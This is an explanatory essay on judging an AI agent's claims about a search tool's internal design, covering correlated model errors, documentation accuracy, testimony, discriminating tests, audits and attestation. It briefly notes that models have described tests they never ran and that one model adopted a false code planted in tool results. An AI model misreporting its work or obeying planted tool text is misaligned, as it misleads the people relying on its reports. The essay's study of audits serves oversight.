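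Alvin Goldman makes the same point about human authorities in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). If followers accept whatever a guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. A second person's agreement adds evidence to the extent that they would be less likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is wrong than when the expert is right.

Language models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and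 had different architectures.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here *k* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The models count as *k* independent models if ρ is 0 and as only one if ρ is 1. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this figure above about 2.6.

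All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the answer counted as right is the majority view of 100 people, so the models' shared errors include some defensible readings. Kohli allowed for how much people disagreed about each item, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

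Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using frontier models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

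The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% compared with 93.3%), because the small models made more mistakes of their own.

Studies of very different tasks found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models sorted students' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions into types. On a scale where 0 is chance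 and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts' labels.

None of these studies covers descriptions of tools. The overlap between agents could well be larger there, because they have read similar technical writing about search, and the tool often provides too little evidence to change what that reading led them to expect. As a rough illustration, if three agents count as only 1.4 independent agents, their agreement raises the reader's confidence from 50% to about 59%, whereas three independent agents would raise it to 68%.

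Asking the same agent again is no better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed trials in which models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That model is now old, but the reason should still hold, since a model can repeat a mistake as well as a correct answer.

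Agreement between agents is stronger evidence when they used different sources, for example if one tested the tool and another read its code. If two agents see the same results but name different designs, their disagreement can still show that the results are consistent with both.

### Which sources deserve more weight?

A claim about a tool's components can come from several kinds of source. In descending order of the weight they usually deserve:

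| Source of the claim | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|
| Code that the agent inspected | The server runs a different version, or the agent misread the code |
| The maker's documentation | It is out of date, simplified or exaggerated |
| Tests chosen to separate rival designs | A design that nobody considered gives the same result |
| General tests | Several ordinary designs give the same result |
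| Expectation | This tool is not typical |

One query that distinguishes between the possible designs can give the agent more evidence than the 40 general ones before it. Suppose a certain result from the search tool is 90% likely if the tool has the combined design and 10% likely if it has any of the others. If the agent gets that result, the probability of the combined design rises from 56% to 92%.

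Documentation ranks above tests because a maker normally knows which components are in the tool, while tests can't distinguish designs that behave the same way. Documentation can be good evidence even if makers rarely mention the design. Suppose that 30% of the makers whose tools have a reranker say so in the documentation, and that 2% of the others falsely claim one. The likelihood ratio is then 15, so a claim in the documentation raises the probability of a reranker from 50% to 94%. The agent in the earlier example names the combined design, when it is present, far more often than these makers mention a reranker, but its description is much weaker evidence because it also names that design when it is absent. If 10% of the other makers falsely claimed a reranker because it sounds impressive, the ratio would fall to 3 and the resulting probability to 75%.

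For claims about behaviour, however, a tool's outputs are stronger evidence than its documentation. If the documentation gives a limit of 50 results per search and a call returns 80, the documentation is wrong.

### How accurate is tool documentation?

Shi and colleagues flagged about one MCP tool in ten, and 11.2% of those with a usable description, for a description that disagrees with its code. When they checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand, they found that 8 of the flagged tools had accurate descriptions and 5 of the unflagged ones had faulty descriptions. If those proportions hold for the whole collection, about 13% of the tools with a usable description have a faulty one. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five missed cases.

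Servers with at least three faulty tools made up 8.27% of all servers but accounted for 60.3% of the faults. On servers with more than one faulty tool, about two-thirds of the faults were of that server's most common type, perhaps because its tools came from the same template. A reader who finds one false description should therefore trust the rest of that server's documentation less. Finding no faults across many tools is mildly reassuring.

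The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that claims more than the code can do. Makers have a motive to exaggerate. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose between servers that do the same thing. A server whose description met the researchers' quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The standard includes accuracy, but a model that sees only the description can't check whether it is accurate, so exaggeration may work just as well.

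Wang and colleagues also found that 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers (32%) give the wrong meaning for at least one parameter, and that 3,093 (29%) don't describe return values. Many servers offer several tools, so the share of faulty tools is presumably lower.

The true rates may be worse than those reported in such studies. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, argues that researchers' samples usually favour working or popular servers. In a random draw, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional safety annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked sample, and descriptions may show a similar gap.

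These error rates are at most a loose guide to claims about architecture, which documentation seldom mentions. Of the 17 types of information Lu and colleagues catalogued, only implementation snippets reveal internal design. Makers who bother to mention components have less reason to describe them carelessly, but their descriptions can go out of date without any user noticing, because the tool still works. On balance, documentation seems to deserve its second place for claims about components, provided the reader treats it as the maker's statement and not as the result of an inspection.

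### What a tool says about itself

Some tools describe their own design in their replies. A weather service might add a line that names the source of its forecasts, and a chatbot will usually answer when asked which model it runs on. The value of such a description as evidence depends on how it was produced. If a programmer wrote it into the code, it is a form of documentation and has the same faults. If a language model inside the tool generated it, it may be only that model's prediction of what the design is.

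When DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, it identified itself as ChatGPT to many users, probably because its training data contained a lot of ChatGPT output. A model cannot inspect its own weights or layers. It can give its correct name if its developer trained it to or put the name in its hidden instructions, but in either case the information comes from the developer.

An agent may report a tool's description of itself as fact. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would adopt a false code that the researchers had planted in a made-up assignment task. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, and in none of the 22 scorable trials when it appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. This was a small exploratory study of one model, and it tested codes rather than descriptions of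 software. Still, it suggests that a reader should check whether an agent's claim about a tool came from the tool's own output.

### Separating information from judgement

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem, because their readers usually can't inspect the evidence and a confident sentence may hide an assumption. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress passed a law that requires reviewers to check whether analysts properly express their uncertainty. The intelligence agencies implemented this requirement in 2007 through a directive, ICD 203. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

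The directive requires analysts to separate three things: the underlying information, the assumptions that frame an argument or fill gaps in it, and the judgements that they draw from both. They must also describe the quality of their sources, consider plausible alternatives and name findings that would change their minds. Applied to the search tool, with the invented numbers from above, the agent's report might read:

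- Information: In 40 queries, searches for common nouns returned pages that contain only a synonym, and searches for product codes put the exact match first. I did not compare orderings or see any code.
- Assumptions: The tool does its own searching and has one of three common designs.
- Judgements: It very likely has a keyword index. It likely has embeddings, and it is slightly more likely than not to have a reranker.
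- Alternatives: A keyword index with a synonym list would explain everything I saw. So would a wrapper around another service.

ICD 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" as 80% to 95%, and a "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%. On that scale, the 40 queries raised the probability of the combined design from a roughly even chance to the very bottom of the "likely" range. Under the directive, analysts should also not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The agent might estimate a 56% chance that the tool uses a reranker. It might have low confidence in that estimate because it had to guess how common each design is.

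A format like this makes it much easier to see what the agent is relying on, but the agent can still sort its claims incorrectly. If a "maybe" was dropped from its notes, it could list a guess under "information", and the reader would need the log to catch the mistake.

### Trusting a source without its reasons

Many philosophers would say that this asks too much. People constantly accept what others tell them about distant cities, medical results and their own dates of birth without examining the evidence. Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that humans naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that nobody could learn much without the second tendency. Tyler Burge defends a modern version in *Content Preservation* (1993), in which a person may accept an intelligible statement as true unless there are stronger reasons not to.

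An agent's description of a tool could also count as evidence if its earlier descriptions have usually been correct. Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain how. We trust a good thermometer in the same way, without needing an explanation for each reading. Past accuracy is especially useful for judging language models, because a reader can check it without relying on the model's stated reasons, which may not be what produced the claim.

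The other tradition goes back to David Hume, who held in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony deserves belief only because experience shows that it usually matches the facts. Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer should at least watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or not competent on the subject. C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has personally checked enough of what they have been told to establish that testimony is usually accurate. This is a serious problem for human testimony as a whole, but much less so for agents' descriptions of tools, because researchers can build tools, ask agents about them and count the errors.

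The two sides disagree less about this case than about testimony in general. Even on Burge's view, reasons for doubt can cancel the default of accepting testimony. Here, the agent normally can't see inside the tool, and models have described tests they never ran. The reliability argument still holds despite these doubts, but only if the agent is reliable about this kind of claim. An agent that reports search results faultlessly has earned trust in those reports, but it may have no record of describing rerankers.

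A suitable record would need cases in which someone knows the tool's true design and the agent has the same access as in ordinary use. A high score alone would not be enough. If 95% of the tools in a test have a reranker, an agent that always says "there is a reranker" is right 95% of the time, but its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The test therefore needs many tools without the component, including some that look as if they have it.

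Testing an agent's reliability takes a manageable number of tools. Suppose the agent examines 29 varied tools that have no reranker and never reports one. If its false-positive rate were 10% or higher, the chance of this result would be less than 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the agent also recognises 90% of the tools that do have a reranker, its report of one has a likelihood ratio of about 9 or more. A reader who initially thought a reranker was 50% likely could reasonably raise that to 90% on the agent's report alone. These results would apply only to that model and that kind of tool, and a new version of the model would need its own test.

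The experiments on hidden mechanisms supply very little of this, because most of them score predicted outputs rather than claims about components.

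## How can a claim about a tool's design be tested?

The claim that a search tool "combines keyword and embedding retrieval with a reranker" becomes testable once somebody finds a query for which that design and a rival would return different results. Most of the agent's first 40 queries were ones that any ordinary design would pass. Another 40, chosen for the purpose, can show a good deal more. The procedure has five steps:

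1. Write down the rival designs, including the dull ones.
2. Find inputs for which they would return different outputs.
3. Record the expected outputs before sending anything.
4. Repeat and vary each query, to separate chance from structure.
5. State what result would refute the claim.

The third step matters because an agent that sees the results first can usually fit them to the design it already favours.

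### Choosing queries for the search tool

The earlier list of rival designs omits a tool that combines keywords and embeddings without a reranker. Unless that design is included, no test can specifically support the claim that the tool uses a reranker. The next table adds it and gives the expected result for each design.

| Probe | Keywords, embeddings, reranker | Keywords, embeddings | Keywords, synonym list | Embeddings, exact-match boost |
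|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | Some pages | Some pages | Nothing | Some pages |
| Paraphrase that shares no words with the page | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Product code with one digit wrong | Similar codes | Similar codes | Nothing | Similar codes |
| Real code among unrelated words | Page near the top | Page near the top | Page near the top | Page far down |
| Response time as `limit` grows | Rises, or stays flat | Flat | Flat | Flat |
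| First five results at `limit` 5 and 50 | May differ | Same | Same | Same |

A wrapper has no column because it returns whatever the service behind it returns.

An agent can test whether a search tool uses keywords or embeddings by searching for an invented word such as "florbantic". The word has no synonyms and appears on no page, so a keyword index will find no matches, but an embedding search can still return the pages nearest to the word's embedding. Some shops show bestsellers when a search finds nothing, so the agent should try several invented words and check that the results differ. An empty reply is harder to interpret, because a tool with embeddings may hide pages below a certain similarity.

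For the paraphrases, the agent picks a page it has read, perhaps for an umbrella, and describes the product in words that aren't on the page, such as "something to stop me getting soaked". A list that links "sofa" to "couch" wouldn't match this query to the page. However, a tool could have a design that isn't in the table, using a language model to rewrite the query as "umbrella" and then looking that up in a keyword index. It would find the umbrella but probably return nothing for "florbantic", so the agent needs both probes.

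Searching for the near-miss code is a weaker test. If KX-4477 doesn't exist, a tool that uses embeddings will probably return KX-4471, but so will a keyword index that allows for typos.

None of these three probes distinguishes the combined design from embeddings with an exact-match boost. To tell them apart, the agent can search for "KX-4471 garden hose", where KX-4471 is a sofa. The combined design should keep the sofa near the top, because keyword indexes usually give rare words a high weight. Embeddings with a boost should return mostly hoses, because the boost applies only when a page contains the whole query, and no page contains this one.

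There may be another way to detect a tool that relies on embeddings alone. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that an embedding with too few dimensions cannot return every possible set of pages, whatever the query. If a catalogue has *n* pages and some query must be able to retrieve any set of *k* of them, with scores at least 2γ above all the rest, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy:

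*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. For 10,000 pages, ten results and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 33 dimensions. Embedding models normally have hundreds or thousands, so the theorem by itself doesn't rule out an embedding model for a shop of this size. But Weller and colleagues found that even leading embedding models did badly on questions as simple as "who likes apples?" over short texts that list what people like. A keyword index could look up "apples". The agent could run a similar test by searching for a minor product feature that many pages mention.

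The last two rows of the table are about the reranker. If the tool's shortlist grows with `limit`, the reranker has more pages to compare, and the reply should take longer. The first five results might also change when the agent raises the limit from 5 to 50, because the reranker could move a page from 30th place to second. If the tool always reranks the same number of pages, neither effect appears. The agent can check for a delay only if it has access to response times, and it should time new queries because a cache may speed up repeated ones.

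### Setting a threshold and reading the results

Suppose the agent writes ten queries for each of the first four probes and sends each query three times. The repeats show how much the replies vary by chance, and the ten different wordings show whether a result depends on how one query was phrased.

The agent also needs to set a threshold before the test. Suppose that a tool with embeddings finds the right page for 70% of paraphrases and that a tool with a synonym list finds it for 5%, by luck. The agent could reject the synonym list if at least four of the ten paraphrases succeed, and reject embeddings if fewer do. A tool with a synonym list would reach four successes only about 0.1% of the time, and a tool with embeddings would get fewer than four about 1% of the time. These error rates assume that the paraphrases succeed or fail independently. The 70% and 5% are guesses unless somebody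 has measured them on tools of known design.

Now suppose that the results are as follows:

- Every invented word returns pages, and different words return different pages.
- Eight of the ten paraphrases find the right page.
- The near-miss codes return similar codes.
- Nine of the ten codes among unrelated words bring up the right page in the top three.
- Neither the response time nor the first five results change with the limit.

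The agent can now reject the synonym list and the exact-match boost, at least in the forms it wrote down. It still can't tell whether the combined design includes a reranker, or whether the tool implements the design itself or wraps a service that works the same way.

The unchanged times and results are weak evidence against a reranker. Suppose 60% of tools that use keywords and embeddings have a reranker, and four in five of those rerank a fixed number of pages. The agent would see no change 80% of the time if the tool has a reranker and nearly always if it doesn't. Seeing no change would therefore lower the probability of a reranker from 60% to about 55%.

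### A fingerprint that stopped working

A test can look perfect on the cases used to develop it and then do much worse on new ones. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, August 2026) tested a cheap way to check whether two services run language models from the same family, which customers who buy access through a reseller might want to know.

Many services report how many tokens a prompt contains. Two models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, should give the same counts, apart from a fixed difference if one service adds hidden instructions. Chen sent the same 30 texts to both services, including English, Chinese, computer code and emoji. For each text *x*ᵢ, the difference between the counts is:

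*d*ᵢ = *c*(B, *x*ᵢ) − *c*(A, *x*ᵢ)

The score is the share of texts that have the most common difference. If service B reports five more tokens than service A for 27 of the 30 texts, the score is 0.9.

The study covered 24 pairs of models, 12 for development and 12 held out. In each set, six pairs matched models from the same family and six matched models from different families, going by the models' public names. Testing every pair three times took 4,320 calls. In the development set, the same-family pairs all scored at least 0.789 and the others at most 0.533. Chen set the threshold at 0.725 and froze it before testing the held-out pairs.

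| | Development | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with enough data in all three runs | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Same-family pairs detected, among those | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Different-family pairs rejected, among those | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

The fingerprint therefore produced an answer for only 50% of the holdout pairs, and it detected only 50% of the eligible same-family pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for that detection rate runs from 15% to 85%. The fingerprint made no errors on different-family pairs, but there were only two of them, so the 95% interval for its accuracy there starts at 34%.

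In one of the failures, dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.433 in the holdout, though the same two models had passed in development with 0.789. A change in the tokenizer, the hidden instructions or the way the service counts tokens could explain the drop, but the counts don't show which. Chen concludes that a high score is good evidence of a shared tokenizer and request format, but that models in one family need not share them.

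In the study, Chen froze the threshold by recording a hash of the file that contained it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An agent could likewise record a hash of its predictions for the search tool.

Chen also used the holdout pairs only once. Anyone who adjusts the method after seeing these failures needs new pairs to test it on. Likewise, if the agent changes its paraphrase threshold after seeing the results, it should write new paraphrases.

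Repeating the runs also helped. One development pair, two Qwen3 models, scored between 0.667 and 1 across runs, so a single run could have put it below the threshold.

Finally, Chen classed comparisons with too little data as "uninformative" rather than "different". A run counted only if both services returned valid counts for at least 20 texts and at least 80% of the texts. In the holdout, 189 requests failed, often because of rate limits, and another 157 replies arrived without a count. If Chen had scored missing data as zero, the method would have appeared to reject all six different-family pairs correctly, although four of them lacked the data for a proper comparison. For the search tool, a rate-limit error must not count as an empty list of results. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents a fingerprinting method for embedding models that similarly allows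 the answers "not on the list" and "not sure".

### Testing the agent on known tools

To test how far to trust the agent, researchers could build several dozen search tools with the same interface and product pages, some with a reranker and some without. The set would include decoys, such as a keyword index with a synonym list large enough to handle most paraphrases, or a tool that has no reranker but waits longer when the limit is higher. The agent would get a fixed number of queries for each tool, then name its components and give a probability for each.

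The researchers could count the agent's correct and false mentions of each component to calculate the likelihood ratio of its descriptions. They could score its stated probabilities with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. The average score assumes that half the tools have a reranker.

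| Agent's probability of a reranker | Score if present | Score if absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.45 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% if present, 10% if absent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An agent that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated when half the tools have a reranker, but its answers don't distinguish the tools that have one from those that don't. Researchers should therefore not report calibration alone. Some of the decoys should also behave exactly like a tool with a different design. For those, the best possible answer is to give each design a probability equal to its share of the test, and an agent that claims to be certain will score worse than one that admits it can't tell.

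Collecting the probabilities should be easy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a researcher can ask for a confidence score alongside each action with little extra effort. If the agent gave its first estimate before sending any queries, the researcher could see how much the testing added to what it already expected.

No published benchmark appears to do all of this. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close for computer hardware. It gives agents chip designs that the researchers made themselves, either with full access to the circuit or as a sealed simulation. In the sealed task, the agent had to find eight planted faults, and it succeeded in five of 14 valid runs. The researchers check that each solution can be derived from what the agent receives, and that simply copying the circuit scores zero. As in Chen's study, they count invalid runs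 separately from failures.

But agents can pass without studying the design. When the researchers reworded the instructions for one circuit, the share of the agent's actions that examined the circuit's structure fell from 33% to 2%. Its pass rate barely changed, from six of nine runs to three of five. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a pass rate doesn't show understanding. They score what the agent builds from its knowledge, not its description of the parts or its confidence.

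*AuditBench* (2026) scores written descriptions. Its agents investigate language models with hidden behaviours and submit ten predictions, and another model judges whether any of them is correct. Nine wrong predictions carry no penalty if the tenth is right, so this rewards guessing widely. The predictions also concern how a model behaves, not how it is built. *GameReplica* (2026) has agents rebuild 25 web games from the outside, at five levels of difficulty. The best agent scored 71.6% and the others between 4% and 43%, but the score depends on how the copy behaves. Hallinan and colleagues already have search tools of known design, but they currently score task success and choice of tool. To test claims about design, they would mainly need to change the questions.

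*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) scores a model's confidence separately, using a version of chess where each side secretly chooses which piece is royal. On every turn, the model states how likely each of its opponent's pieces is to be the royal one. In two batches of games, the model captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and only one was. A model can win despite this overconfidence, so a test that recorded only wins would miss it.

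### When should somebody look inside?

More queries can't distinguish between designs that would return the same outputs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) applies this to services built on language models. If a shopping assistant recommends Brand X 60% of the time, its model may have learned that rate in training, or a separate layer may have raised it from 30%. Camargo lists ways that could determine which happened, including privileged access, running a reference copy, and attestation, which is a signed statement of what software is running.

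Whether to seek access to a tool's code or network traffic depends on what is at stake. A customer shopping for a sofa has no reason to care whether the store's search uses a reranker. But if a file search secretly uploads queries, as in Shi and colleagues' example, the disk's owner would want to know, and such access might reveal the uploads in minutes.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the general case for looking inside. They give several reasons:

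- A system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their choice can bias the result.
- Auditors can't study the parts separately. For example, they can't tell a model's own caution from a filter placed in front of it.
- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the underlying fault in place.
- As Moore showed for state machines, a finite number of queries can't rule out a fault without further assumptions.

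They also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, their term for access to documentation, training data, development records and the developer's own test results. This might be enough to test a claim about a tool's components, since a design document that matches the running code would show what the components are.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs show how the system really behaves. The same test also works on systems with different designs, and black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. The argument seems right for claims about behaviour, where reading the code is no substitute for running the tool. But it doesn't answer Casper and colleagues' second point, which matters most for claims about architecture.

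In practice, developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, and inspection takes time and skilled people. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have managed similar problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also object because an audit may expose poor performance or create legal liability. When they wrote, all publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had been black-box.

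Supervised access is a compromise in which an auditor could work in a secure room at the company, or send analyses to a system that runs them on the real model without letting anyone copy it. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real model. For the search tool, the customer might submit a script that lists which components handle a query, and get back the list without seeing the code. Someone still has to supervise this process, because some harmless-looking outputs can be enough to reconstruct a model's parameters.

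### Signed evidence of what is running

An inspection covers only the code the inspector saw, and the maker can change that code afterward. Attestation can reveal such a change. The maker runs the tool in a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. The processor computes a hash of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can compare the signed hash with the hash of the code an inspector approved. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved hashes and trust in the manufacturer.

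The hash only identifies the code, so somebody still has to read the code to learn how it works. Attestation of a wrapper would also provide no evidence about the outside service that does the searching.

Researchers have extended the idea so that the owner can keep the model secret. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the owner loads an encrypted model into the protected area, where the auditor's tests run on it. The signed result links the model's hash to the audit's hash, and a later signature can link a particular answer to that model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records intermediate results at several points in the model's computation. The customer chooses a section to be recomputed in a protected area, and a mismatch would reveal that the provider had substituted another model.

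Customers can't yet get attestation from the main AI services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026. Google and Amazon rent out protected computing, but not for the models customers call through the companies' AI platforms, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. Ansari rates attestation as two to three years from deployment, and attributes the delay more to product decisions than to missing technology. Signed certificates for each answer, and mathematical proofs that a certain model produced it, might take five to ten years. These ratings come from one researcher, although a second rater agreed on five of the seven mechanisms in a sample. A shop that runs its own search code could probably rent protected machines for it now, but couldn't yet attest a commercial model that the code calls.

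### A model report

Until the shop offers inspection or attestation, the agent can only report what its tests support. With the invented results and proportions from this example, it might write:

"I tested `search` with 40 queries, three times each, and compared results and response times at limits of 5 and 50. I recorded my predictions first. I have not seen its code or any documentation of its design."

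| | Claim | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Invented words return pages, and different words return different ones | Ten words, in the log | 99% |
| Observed | Eight of ten paraphrases found a page that shares no words with them | In the log | 99% |
| Observed | Raising the limit changed neither the response time nor the first five results | In the log | 99% |
| Inferred | The search uses embeddings | A synonym list should have failed on both invented words and paraphrases | 95% |
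| Inferred | It has a keyword index | Nine of ten product codes stayed in the top three among unrelated words; a boost for single words could do the same | 90% |
| Assumed | It has a reranker | My tests could not settle this; the figure is mostly my guess at how common rerankers are | 55% |
| Assumed | The shop runs the search itself | No test bears on this; I guess that a quarter of such tools are wrappers | 75% |

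I would withdraw the claim about embeddings if new paraphrases mostly failed. To settle the last two rows, I would need to see the code or ask the shop.
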